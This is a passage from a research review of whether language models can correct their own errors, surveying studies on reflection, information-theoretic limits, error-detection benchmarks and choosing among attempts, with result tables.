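Starting accuracy matters for individual questions as well as whole datasets. In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) had a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answer each HotpotQA question four times independently. The model then criticized each answer, and a final prompt showed it all four answers with their criticisms. Overall accuracy on 1,000 hand-checked questions was 76.2%, compared with 80.3% for a single ordinary answer.

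For questions that people had rated as medium in difficulty, reflection helped when three or all four of the answers were wrong. It often did harm when two or all four were right, but not when three were. For hard questions, it did harm only when all four answers were right. For easy questions, it helped only when exactly three were wrong.

Li and colleagues then used ten answers per question, altering the prompts for some of them to produce more errors. Reflection stopped helping once about 50% of the answers were right for hard questions, 30% for medium ones and 20% for easy ones. The turning point therefore varies with difficulty, and a rule of thumb that puts it at half is too simple. Chenghao Yang's 2026 dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment*, includes the same experiment with the 2024 results.

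Some of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. Reflection can break almost no answers when every sampled answer is wrong, and it can fix almost none when they are all right. Mixed cases are more informative, although comparing several answers is a different task from reviewing one. The rule is also hard to apply, because it requires knowing how many of the answers are right. Li and colleagues had little success asking GPT-4 to estimate this, and they suggest using agreement among the answers as a rough substitute.

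### Whether stronger models fix fewer of their errors

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that weaker models fix a larger share of their own errors. The test used 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and asked three models to check their wrong solutions:

| Model | First accuracy | Errors fixed | Fix rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 | 16.7% | 6–35% |
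| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 45 of 168 | 26.8% | 20–34% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 | 29.1% | 22–37% |

The evidence that the two models' fix rates differ is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and three more fixes would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. Under a standard test for comparing two proportions, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if both models had the same underlying fix rate.

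The models also had different errors to fix. The problems DeepSeek got wrong are probably harder on average than those GPT-3.5 got wrong, so the two rates don't measure the same ability. A fairer comparison would use problems that both models missed, or give both the same wrong solutions.

Li's explanation is that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weak models make more calculation slips. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the models' own classification of their errors. The number of errors they classified is also unclear. The shares given for DeepSeek are 44%, 33% and 22%, but no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44% or 22%.

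Other results don't show a consistent relation between accuracy and fix rate. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that on GSM8K, Llama3-70B fixed 48.1% of its errors and Llama3-8B fixed 44.9%, while Qwen2.5-72B fixed 7.5% and Qwen2.5-7B fixed 14.5%. Each model was also correcting a different set of errors.

Even with equal fix rates, a stronger model would gain less because it has fewer wrong answers to fix. Li tested revision only on wrong answers and so did not measure the break rate, but the counts are enough to calculate the break rate that would cancel each model's gain. DeepSeek's five fixes would be cancelled out if the same prompt broke five of its 470 right answers, or about 1%. For GPT-3.5, the prompt would have to break 45 of 332, or almost 14%.

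## Whether a second look without new information can improve an answer in principle

The fix rates in these experiments are rarely zero, so models do sometimes correct an answer without new information. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found it puzzling that a model able to correct its answer had not given the correct one in the first place.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" (Huang et al., 2023) suggests that a second look without new information mostly can't improve an answer. A well-trained model with a well-designed prompt should already give the best answer it can for that prompt and decoding method. Asking it to review that answer adds text but no information about the question, and may pull the model away from its best answer.

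A first answer is often one random draw, so a model that answers a question correctly in 60% of samples can still get it wrong on a single try. Huang and colleagues improved accuracy by taking a vote among several sampled answers, which shows that single answers left room for improvement. Reviewing an answer may not be the best way to get that improvement, though.

### What the data processing inequality limits

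A common argument against self-correction is that a model cannot create information about the right answer by consulting itself. It relies on a theorem called the data processing inequality. *Mutual information*, written I(X;Y), measures how many bits of uncertainty about X disappear when someone learns Y. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, state it for a chain X → Y → Z:

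I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

For example, no editing of a blurred photograph can recover a number plate that the camera failed to record.

To apply this to self-correction, let T be the true answer, Q the prompt, W the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and A₁ and A₂ its first and second answers. The model computes both answers from Q and W, apart from some random choices of words that have nothing to do with T. The chain is therefore T → (Q, W) → A₂, and

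I(T;A₂) ≤ I(T;Q,W)

A model's answer cannot carry more information about the truth than the prompt and the weights together, no matter how many times the model reviews it. If the model never learned an obscure person's birthday and the prompt doesn't give it, a review can't supply it.

In intrinsic self-correction, the model uses the question and its weights again, along with its first answer, so its second answer can contain more information about T than the first. The data processing inequality would rule this out only if the model worked from its first answer alone, as in the chain T → A₁ → A₂.

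Suppose a model is asked whether 7,919 is prime and immediately guesses that it isn't. On the second pass it divides 7,919 by each of the 23 primes below 89 and gets a remainder every time. No larger prime needs testing, because 89 squared is 7,921, so the model correctly changes its answer. It received no new information between the two attempts, but the question already determined the answer, and the first attempt lacked only the calculation.

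Any well-posed problem in mathematics determines its answer, so the entropy H(T|Q), which measures in bits the uncertainty about the answer T given the question Q, is zero. The model lacks the computation needed to find that answer. Zenil and colleagues similarly distinguish the information available in principle from the part that a procedure can extract with limited computation.

The accuracy of a model's answers also differs from how much information they carry about the truth. On yes-or-no questions where "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, each answer from a model that is always wrong carries one bit of information. Reversing all its answers would raise accuracy from 0% to 100% without adding information.

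### Extra steps and easier checks

The case for a second look therefore depends on the extra computation it provides. A language model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing a longer text gives it more steps. A review adds steps, but so does reasoning for longer before answering.

A review does have one thing that a first attempt lacks, which is a complete answer to check. Checking an answer can take far less work than finding one, as in this small satisfiability problem. Three statements, *a*, *b* and *c*, can each be true or false, and they must meet four conditions:

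1. *a* is true or *b* is true.
2. *a* is false or *c* is true.
3. *b* is false or *c* is true.
4. *a* is false or *c* is false.

Checking the proposal "*a* false, *b* true, *c* true" takes one reading of the four conditions, whereas a blind search may have to try all eight combinations. With 50 statements there are about a quadrillion combinations, but a check still reads each condition just once. There are quick ways to find a solution when every condition offers only two alternatives, as here, but nobody knows a quick method that works for every problem whose conditions offer three or more. A failed check can also help locate the error. If *a* and *c* are true and *b* is false, only the fourth condition fails, so *a* or *c* has to change.

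For many tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. The obvious way to check a long multiplication is to do it again, and someone guessing a film reviewer's rating from the review has no list of conditions to check the guess against.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) contains a more basic objection. Computational complexity theory describes how many steps an algorithm needs. If a language model works by approximate retrieval, reproducing patterns from text it has seen, the complexity of a task should not affect how well the model does it. On this view, a check is easy for a model only if its training data contained similar checks. Such examples may be scarce, since Tsui found that words such as "Wait" are nearly absent from several common training sets for chat models.

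A model can also calculate correctly and still give the wrong verdict. When Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 expressions for the Game of 24 that all equalled 24, it calculated 81.6% of them correctly but accepted only 79.1%.

The objection applies only to the extent that the model is retrieving. It shows that a task that is easy for a computer to check may not be easy for a language model to check. It does not rule out a model working through the check in writing, condition by condition, though whether a particular model does this reliably has to be measured.

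### People and models given the same second look

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models revise answers. Each participant answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer and a short explanation, and could keep or change that answer. The earlier answer was the participant's own or came from another person or model.

Each of the three tasks had about 10 to 15 participants, who were crowdworkers without special expertise. In the first task, they read 908 film reviews and estimated the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with each. The second, MalAlgoQA, had 709 mathematics questions, each with a selected answer that might be wrong, and participants chose which of four explanations led to that answer. The third, TISER, had 250 questions about the order of events, and another language model marked the answers.

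The table shows the first and second results. The film rating figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| | Film ratings (error) | MalAlgoQA | TISER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
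| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
| People, average | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |

The models' accuracy barely changed on the two tasks with objective answers, and their film ratings became worse. People improved on all three tasks. Tao and colleagues report human gains of 6.0% on MalAlgoQA and 17.8% on film ratings, but these are relative changes. The first is a rise of five percentage points, and the second is a reduction in squared error. People also had more room to improve on film ratings, because they started with larger errors than any of the models. After revising, they were still less accurate than four of the five models had been at first.

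Tao and colleagues also ran the second pass ten times with the earlier answer visible and ten times without it. This is a better test than comparing first and second answers, because it separates the effect of reviewing an answer from the effect of trying again. On MalAlgoQA, seeing the earlier answer made no significant difference to four models and lowered Claude's accuracy by two points. On film ratings, all five models did worse when they saw the earlier answer.

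On TISER, Claude scored 54.8% with its earlier answer and 53.0% without it. Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly from reflection, but they mark this gain as significant in their table, with a p-value of 0.002. It would remain significant after a standard correction for the 15 comparisons they made, though it amounts to only four or five questions out of 250.

The prompt caused part of the loss of accuracy in the film ratings by asking the model to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings and lost less accuracy. Tao and colleagues suggest that the remaining loss comes from a drift towards the models' default ratings, but they do not rule out other explanations. The prompt also described the earlier rating as another annotator's, apparently even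 when it was the model's own, so the results may not apply to a model that sees its earlier answer in its own turn of the conversation.

When people and models revised one another's answers, people improved the answers from almost every source, or at least did not make them worse. Models usually made each other's film ratings worse but improved people's ratings, which were less accurate to begin with. Tao and colleagues conclude that the revision step causes the problem, rather than poor first answers.

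They then told the models whether each MalAlgoQA answer was right, without revealing the correct one. Accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with unaided review. After learning that an answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 found the right one 41.3% of the time and Claude 37.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the other three options. GPT-4o did no better than guessing, and Mistral Large and Llama succeeded only about 17% of the time. These two benefited mainly because they stopped changing right answers.

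An appendix adds two OpenAI models from 2025, again on MalAlgoQA. Averaged over five runs, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.78% to 96.36% and GPT-5.2's from 84.21% to 83.14%. Tao and colleagues don't explain why GPT-5.2 scored about 13 points below the smaller model. The results show no benefit for these newer models on this task, but GPT-5-mini had little room to improve, and neither model was run on the other two tests.

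### Whether missing information explains the failure

Tao and colleagues offer a general explanation for their results. They claim that without external information, a model that conditions on its own answer cannot reduce uncertainty about the right one. They define the gain from a revision as

I(y\*; ŷ₂ | x, ŷ₁)

This is the information that the second answer ŷ₂ carries about the true answer y\*, beyond what the question x and the first answer ŷ₁ already provide. Mutual information can't be negative, but Tao and colleagues report negative gains. The quantity they measured is a different one, the reduction in cross-entropy. For MalAlgoQA it equals

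log₂(q₂/q₁)

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of runs that give the right answer before and after revision. They acknowledge that this measure restates accuracy, and that the version for film ratings restates squared error. It is therefore not additional evidence for their explanation.

Information theory allows this measured gain to be positive. If a model gives the right answer in five runs out of ten, and in eight after checking, the gain is log₂(8/5), or about 0.68 bits. The gain comes from making better use of the question. Llama3-8B improved in this way on GSM8K in experiments by Yang and colleagues.

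The explanation would also rule out the improvement seen in humans, because a person reviewing their own answer receives no new information either. But some of that improvement may have come from review by other people. The statistics on agreement between annotators combine reviews of a person's own answers with reviews of other people's, and the accuracy figures may do the same.

The experiment is good evidence that these models gained little from this kind of review on these tasks, but it does not show that improvement was impossible.

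Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, applies the information argument to the model as a judge. Let C record whether an answer G is correct, let S be the judge's score, and let Z stand for blind spots that the model has both when answering and when judging. Brilliant assumes that, once G and Z are known, the score says nothing more about correctness. It follows that

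I(C;S|G) ≤ I(C;Z|G)

Under this assumption, the judge's score is only as informative as the blind spots themselves, and repeating the review cannot raise that limit.

The limit depends mainly on the assumption. If a model rereads the satisfiability problem and correctly checks each condition, its score depends on the question, so the assumption fails and the limit no longer applies. Brilliant acknowledges that its results are conditional, but mentions mainly outside help, such as running a program, as a way to avoid the limit. Careful calculation by the model itself could also avoid it.

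A second result in the preprint doesn't need this assumption. If a judge accepts 99% of wrong answers, its approval can raise the odds that an answer is right by only about 1%, even if it accepts every right answer.

### Reflection as a search for the first wrong step

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, calculate how much a model could gain by reflecting on failed attempts. They treat a solution as a chain of steps. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each step right, it will complete a 30-step solution correctly about once in 800 independent attempts, and a 60-step solution about once in 650,000.

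Learning where an attempt first went wrong rules out every solution that begins with the same mistake, while learning only that it failed rules out just that attempt. Suppose a problem has 20 steps with two options at each, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible paths is right. A model that always identified its first wrong step and never repeated it would need at most 21 attempts, because each failure would reveal another step of the right path.

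The theorem of Wolf and colleagues requires less than perfect reflection. Once the model has made the same mistake *m* times, it must identify the first wrong step with a probability of at least *r*. Each time it does so, the relative likelihood of that step must fall by a factor of e^(−η). The number of attempts needed then grows no faster than

nWm + (nW/(rη)) log(1/γ) + (1/r²) log(1/δ)

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Here *n* is the number of steps, *W* is the largest number of options at any step, γ is the lowest probability that the model gives to continuing correctly from a correct partial solution, and δ is the acceptable risk of failure. With the other quantities fixed, doubling the length of the solution roughly doubles the number of attempts. With independent attempts, the number grows exponentially.

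Wolf and colleagues also show when reflection fails. If the model finds errors only in the second half of a solution until it has eliminated them all, its chance of choosing the right first step stays the same for the first 2^(n/2) attempts. Reinforcing steps that look right is also risky, because reinforcing a wrong one lowers the chance of success.

The theorem requires only moderate ability to locate the first wrong step, but it also assumes that the search stops when the model produces a correct solution and continues after every incorrect one. This requires a perfect judge of complete answers, such as an oracle label or a sound verifier. Wolf and colleagues extend the result to allow a limited number of false alarms about correct steps, but not a judge that accepts a wrong solution and ends the search.

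The researchers tested the first assumption with Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, a small model, on arithmetic chains and equations that each contained one planted error. The model often identified the exact step with the error but sometimes chose a later one. The researchers also found that reasoning models can return to steps they have already rejected, which the theorem does not allow. The researchers consider these loops a major cause of failed solutions.

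### Revision as learning from scored answers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, examine how a model could use a judgement of its answer once it has one. They treat self-correction as learning from a context that contains a question, several answers and a score for each. Developers use similar data to train models on human preferences, but here the model's weights stay fixed.

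They prove this is possible in a simplified problem where questions and answers are lists of numbers and the right answer is a linear function of the question. They show that a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, can have weights that make its layers imitate a step of gradient descent, the standard training method of reducing error by small adjustments. Here, the adjustment moves the output towards answers with higher scores.

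The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on ordinary text produces them. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore trained a small transformer on the simplified problem. Its errors shrank as it was given more scored answers and grew when random numbers replaced some of the scores.

The theory assumes fairly accurate scores and doesn't explain how a model would produce them. In the experiment with numbers, the scores came from the procedure that generated the answers, so they were external feedback. The result supports the claim that a model can use accurate scores, but provides little evidence about whether it can produce them.

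Wang, Wu and colleagues tested real models on tasks where they expected accurate judgements. One involved jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content. When Vicuna-7B checked and rewrote its answers, the success rate of one attack fell from 95% to 1%. The models' checks were right nearly every time. On questions about social bias, the model improved more in the categories where its checks were more accurate. But accurate judgements are not always enough. A Qwen-1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters did not improve even when the experimenters supplied correct judgements.

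### Sharpening a model towards its most probable answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that a model cannot create information by processing its own outputs. They propose that self-improvement can instead draw out knowledge the model already has but rarely uses. They call this *sharpening*, which they define as any process that makes a model more likely to give the answers it scores highly. In their main theory, the score is the probability the model assigns to the complete answer.

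A model can easily calculate this probability for a given answer. Finding the most probable answer can be much harder, and in the worst case it is at least as hard as solving satisfiability problems. So a language model also has a gap between checking and finding, whatever the question is about. This partly answers the objection about retrieval, but the check measures probability rather than truth.

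Choosing the most probable word at each step doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Suppose a model begins with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A", ten endings are equally likely, while after "B" there is only one. Choosing word by word produces an answer that begins with "A" and has a probability of 6%, although the answer that begins with "B" has a probability of 40%. This helps explain how a second look could improve an answer without new information, since the first answer may be the best that a particular method of choosing words can produce and still not be the model's most probable answer.

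One form of sharpening samples many answers to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and trains the model on it. It doesn't edit any answers, so it is closer to self-consistency than to review. The number of samples it needs depends on how often the model already produces its most probable answer. If that answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it takes about 1,000 samples on average to appear once. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, methods that can only sample answers and read their probabilities can't avoid needing more samples as this probability falls.

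Sharpening improves accuracy only if the highest-scoring answers also tend to be right. The theorems show when training will favour the most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. Huang, Block and colleagues provide some evidence that more probable answers tend to be right. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 answers was often more accurate than the word-by-word method. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Phi-3.5-Mini also tended to assign higher probabilities to its correct solutions. But if a model's most probable answer is a common misconception, sharpening will make the misconception more frequent.

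Zenil and colleagues raise a related concern. When the same model proposes answers, sets the target and judges the results, a higher score may mean only that its answers match its own judgments more closely. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* goes further and argues that models cannot critique their own plans and so cannot improve by training on data they generate. That conclusion is too broad if it extends beyond planning, because a model's probabilities may distinguish right answers from wrong ones in mathematics even if its written critiques of plans do not.

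## Finding one's own errors

Researchers can test a model's judgement separately from its ability to revise by showing it a finished answer and asking whether the answer is wrong and, if so, which step went wrong first. Many of these tests use answers written by another model, because marking every step by hand is expensive and researchers can reuse a marked set. Those answers are off-policy, so the results may not carry over to a model's own answers.

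### Measuring a judge

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when most of the answers are right, as they are for a good model. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are right. A judge that approves everything is 95% accurate, although its false acceptance rate is 100%. A judge that catches 80% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones is only 89.5% accurate, but far more useful for finding errors. When most answers are wrong, a judge that rejects everything also scores high accuracy.

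*ProcessBench* (2024) is a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions on which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Its score combines two figures, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains. If *a* is the accuracy on faulty solutions, where the judge must name the first wrong step, and *c* is the share of sound solutions that it passes, the score is their harmonic mean:

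2*ac*/(*a* + *c*)

A judge that approves every solution scores zero, while one that locates 80% of the errors and passes 90% of the sound solutions scores 84.7%. A judge gets no credit for rejecting a faulty solution if it names the wrong step, so the score can understate its ability to distinguish faulty solutions from sound ones.

This score is called F1, but other studies use that name for the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Recall* is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, or one minus the false acceptance rate. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. As shown earlier, precision falls as errors become rarer, so test sets with a high share of wrong answers overstate it.

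### Locating the wrong step

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding errors separately from correcting them. The researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of problem: sorting words, tracking swapped objects, logical deduction, arithmetic and completing sequences of brackets. In one solution, PaLM 2 put "phone" and "ponderosa" in the right order but left "hypochlorite" out of the combined list. People without special expertise marked the first wrong step in solutions to four of the tasks, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly. A program marked most of the bracket solutions.

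Five models had to name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, getting 52.9% right overall when it gave a yes or no for each step. PaLM 2, judging its own solutions, got at most 24.7% right. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing about each step, it scored 90.7% on tracking objects and 10.3% on logical deduction.

Closer checking also produced more false alarms. Accuracy on correct solutions fell when the models judged each step instead of the whole solution, and fell again when they reasoned about each step. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each extra check is another chance to report an error that isn't there. If a judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, it would accept only 54% of correct 12-step solutions.

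They then gave PaLM 2 the marked location of its error. Their program deleted the wrong step and everything after it, sampled up to eight replacements to find one that differed from the original, and let the model continue from there. As a control, they did the same from a randomly chosen step. The figures are percentages of initially wrong answers fixed and initially right answers broken:

| | Fixed, true location | Fixed, random location | Broken, true location | Broken, random location |
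|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

PaLM 2 fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers when it retried from the true location of the mistake as when it retried from a random location. Random locations also produced gains, so some of the improvement came from trying again. The true location is itself external feedback, and it revealed both that an error existed and where it was. Solutions without a mistake were left unchanged, so PaLM 2 could turn a right answer into a wrong one only if it had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

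Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck in self-correction. In a simulation, correction fixed more wrong answers than it spoiled right ones on most tasks once mistakes were located correctly 60% to 70% of the time. None of the five models reached that accuracy overall. A smaller PaLM 2 model, trained on four of the tasks and tested on the fifth, located mistakes better than the large PaLM 2 model in four cases out of five, but its best score was 37.7%.

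Li's experiment, described earlier, seems to contradict this, because hints about the location of the error made two of the three models worse at correcting it:

| | Wrong answers | Called wrong | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 |

DeepSeek fixed three more errors with hints than without them, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that hints hurt all the models. That difference is too small to show that the hints helped, but the declines for GPT-3.5 and Claude are larger than chance would normally produce.

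The disagreement most likely comes from the source of the hints. Li used each model's own guess about where it had gone wrong and didn't report how often the guesses were right. Claude recognized only about 10% of its wrong answers as wrong, so its guesses were probably poor. The models also still had the whole wrong solution in their context, while Tyen's program had removed the faulty part.

The two experiments also used different baselines. Li compared hints with an unaided review, whereas Tyen and colleagues compared true locations with random ones and did not test an unaided review. It can therefore be true both that an accurate location helps and that a bad guess can mislead. Li recommends running the test again with locations marked by people, which would show whether a correct hint helps on Li's problems too.

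In Li's detection test, the models judged only wrong answers, so GPT-3.5's 82% detection rate could reflect a tendency to call any answer wrong. Claude called only 15 answers wrong when asked for a verdict alone, but it fixed 43. Apparently, a model asked to check and correct a solution can solve the problem again and get it right, even if it would not have rejected its first attempt.

### Whole answers and single claims

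Sorting words and matching brackets are unlike most of what people ask of a language model. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more realistic test called ReaLMistake. It contains 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three tasks. The tasks were to write a mathematics problem that met several requirements, to check each detail of a claim against a passage, and to decide whether a factual question was answerable or contained a false assumption. Experts marked whether each response contained an error.

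Twelve models then judged the responses. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was among them, so part of the test measures how well it judged its own work. The false rejection rates below are approximate, calculated from its average precision and recall over four prompts:

| GPT-4 judging its own responses | Responses with an error | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a problem | 62.1% | 52.0% | about 5% |
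| Checking a claim | 62.9% | 93.2% | 0% |
| Judging answerability | 62.1% | 88.5% | about 5% |

GPT-4 rarely flagged correct responses, but it missed most of the incorrect ones. The January 2024 version did little better on the same responses, missing 88% of the errors in claim checking. Llama 2 70B caught 83% of those errors, but only because it flagged most responses. Its precision was 62.4%, no better than flagging at random. Human experts averaged an F1 of 95.7 on a smaller sample, which shows that the errors were not inherently hard to find.

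Kamoi and colleagues tried to improve the judges by taking the majority of five verdicts, combining several models and giving them written evaluation steps. None of these helped. Listing "error" before "no error" in the options made the models flag errors more often on average, but had little effect on the strongest models.

Evidence also suggests that models can often recognize their own false claims. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. GPT-4, for example, incorrectly answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

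Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 500 questions on each of three topics: prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. The models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working out the answer. The researchers suggest that the model then has to justify that first word, so one error leads to another, which they call *hallucination snowballing*. They then took the false claims from the wrong answers and asked the same model about them in a new conversation. GPT-4 rejected 94% of its invalid flights, 93% of its false factors and 74% of its false claims about senators. ChatGPT rejected about two-thirds of its false claims on average, but only 37% of its false factors.

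These rates don't measure how often a model rejects true claims. Zhang and colleagues checked only false claims, so a model that always answered "no" when asked whether a number is a factor would have scored 100%. The errors were also unusually easy to avoid. Prompting GPT-4 to think step by step cut its average error rate from 83.4% to 3.9%, so most of the original mistakes came from answering before calculating.

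GPT-4's performance in the two studies differs largely because its tasks differed. In ReaLMistake, it had to find any error in a whole response. In the snowballing experiment, the researchers had already isolated the doubtful claim and turned it into a short question. They asked that question in a new conversation, without the earlier answer or any sign of who had made the claim. Such signs can themselves affect the verdict. Because the researchers made all these changes at once, the experiment can't show how much the fresh context and the narrower question each contributed to the improvement.

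### Right answers with wrong steps

A solution to a difficult problem can reach the right final answer despite a mistake in its reasoning. In *ProcessBench*, 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers contained a faulty step. The share was 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for a set of olympiad problems and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Comparing final answers would miss these errors. A model that can judge whether an answer is plausible may therefore be unable to tell whether the reasoning behind it is valid.

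Early reasoning models did better on this test. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B-Preview, which has public weights, detected errors about as well as the larger GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-mini did better than both. Many *process reward models*, which developers train specifically to score each step, did worse on hard problems than general models with a suitable prompt.

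Training a model as a judge can help, but it needs good labels. In a 2026 comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the trained judge that scored best had learned from a large amount of extra step-by-step labeling. A judge trained on automatically guessed labels did very poorly.

Having the correct solution may not be enough either. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models could not locate errors in students' solutions even when given a correct solution for reference. A student may have used a different method, so the model can't just look for the first line that differs from the reference.

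As models improve, their remaining errors become harder to find, and older test sets become less representative. *Hard2Verify* (2025) therefore uses leading models' answers to open-ended problems from recent mathematical olympiads. It also marks errors after the first one, counting any step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong even if the step itself is valid, so a judge has to trace each error through the rest of the proof.

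### Choosing among one's own attempts

Another way to test judgement is to have a model pick the best of several answers it has written. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's choice with a random pick from the same answers. It tested 14 models, including GPT-4-turbo, on mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions.

The model's choice was significantly better than a random pick in only two comparisons, and both gains were small. On GSM8K, GPT-4-turbo's choices raised accuracy from 93.6% to 94.3%, while the 70B LLaMA-2 chat model's choices lowered it from 42.5% to 36.6%. Adding more examples to the prompt did not reliably help.

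The wrong answers were hard to reject because they were plausible. When Jiang and colleagues replaced them with obviously wrong ones, such as numbers 100 times too large, the models chose much better. Choosing between answers can improve accuracy only when some are right and some are wrong. The comparison with a random pick doesn't show how much improvement was possible, so a small gain could mean that the models judged poorly or that few questions had both kinds of answer.

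Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, measured this for agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. They collected 32 attempts at each task by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and had three models score every attempt. A random pick gives the lowest score to expect, and a perfect judge would succeed whenever at least one attempt had worked. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the chosen attempt was successful, for two sets of tasks:

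| Judge | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 42.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, judging its own attempts | 54.2 | 35.8 |
| Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen trained for these tasks | 55.4 | 37.2 |
| GLM-5.2, a much stronger model | 64.6 | 44.0 |
| Perfect judge | 85.0 | 56.2 |

Qwen's choices were clearly better than chance but achieved only 28% of the possible gain on TBLite and 41% on Terminal-Bench. GLM-5.2 achieved 53% and 65%. When judging attempts by Tmax-9B and its own attempts, GLM-5.2 achieved between 52% and 74%. These judges had more evidence than a model rereading an essay, because the record of each attempt included error messages and test results, but they could not run new tests.

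Ranking attempts is easier than deciding whether to accept one. On a task called mlflow-register, only one of Qwen's 32 attempts succeeded, but Qwen scored 31 of them as successes. GLM-5.2 picked out the successful attempt from the same 32. An agent that relied on Qwen's scores to decide when to stop would almost always have stopped at a failed attempt.

A small model's judgement can be more useful when it judges each solution several times. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. They had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, judge each of its own solutions several times, and discarded solutions on which its verdicts were too evenly split. The more agreement they required, the more accurate the remaining verdicts were. Kamoi and colleagues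 had found no benefit from repeated verdicts, but they kept every response, including those with inconsistent verdicts. The puzzles also have explicit conditions that a model can check one by one.

Training on these verdicts raised Gemma's accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% after one round of training on the true labels. The model's judgement therefore provided about 60% of the gain from true labels. With several rounds of feedback and revision, the larger 12B model reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true labels.

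The evidence from 2026 therefore no longer supports the broad claim that models can't find their own errors. The improvement since GPT-4 is hard to quantify because the studies used different tasks and measures, and GLM-5.2 is not the strongest model available. But even GLM-5.2 missed between a quarter and a half of the possible gain when it judged finished agent runs. Suvarna and colleagues also found that weak checking during a task was among the most common causes of failure for all three models.

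## Correcting an error in one's own turn and in someone else's

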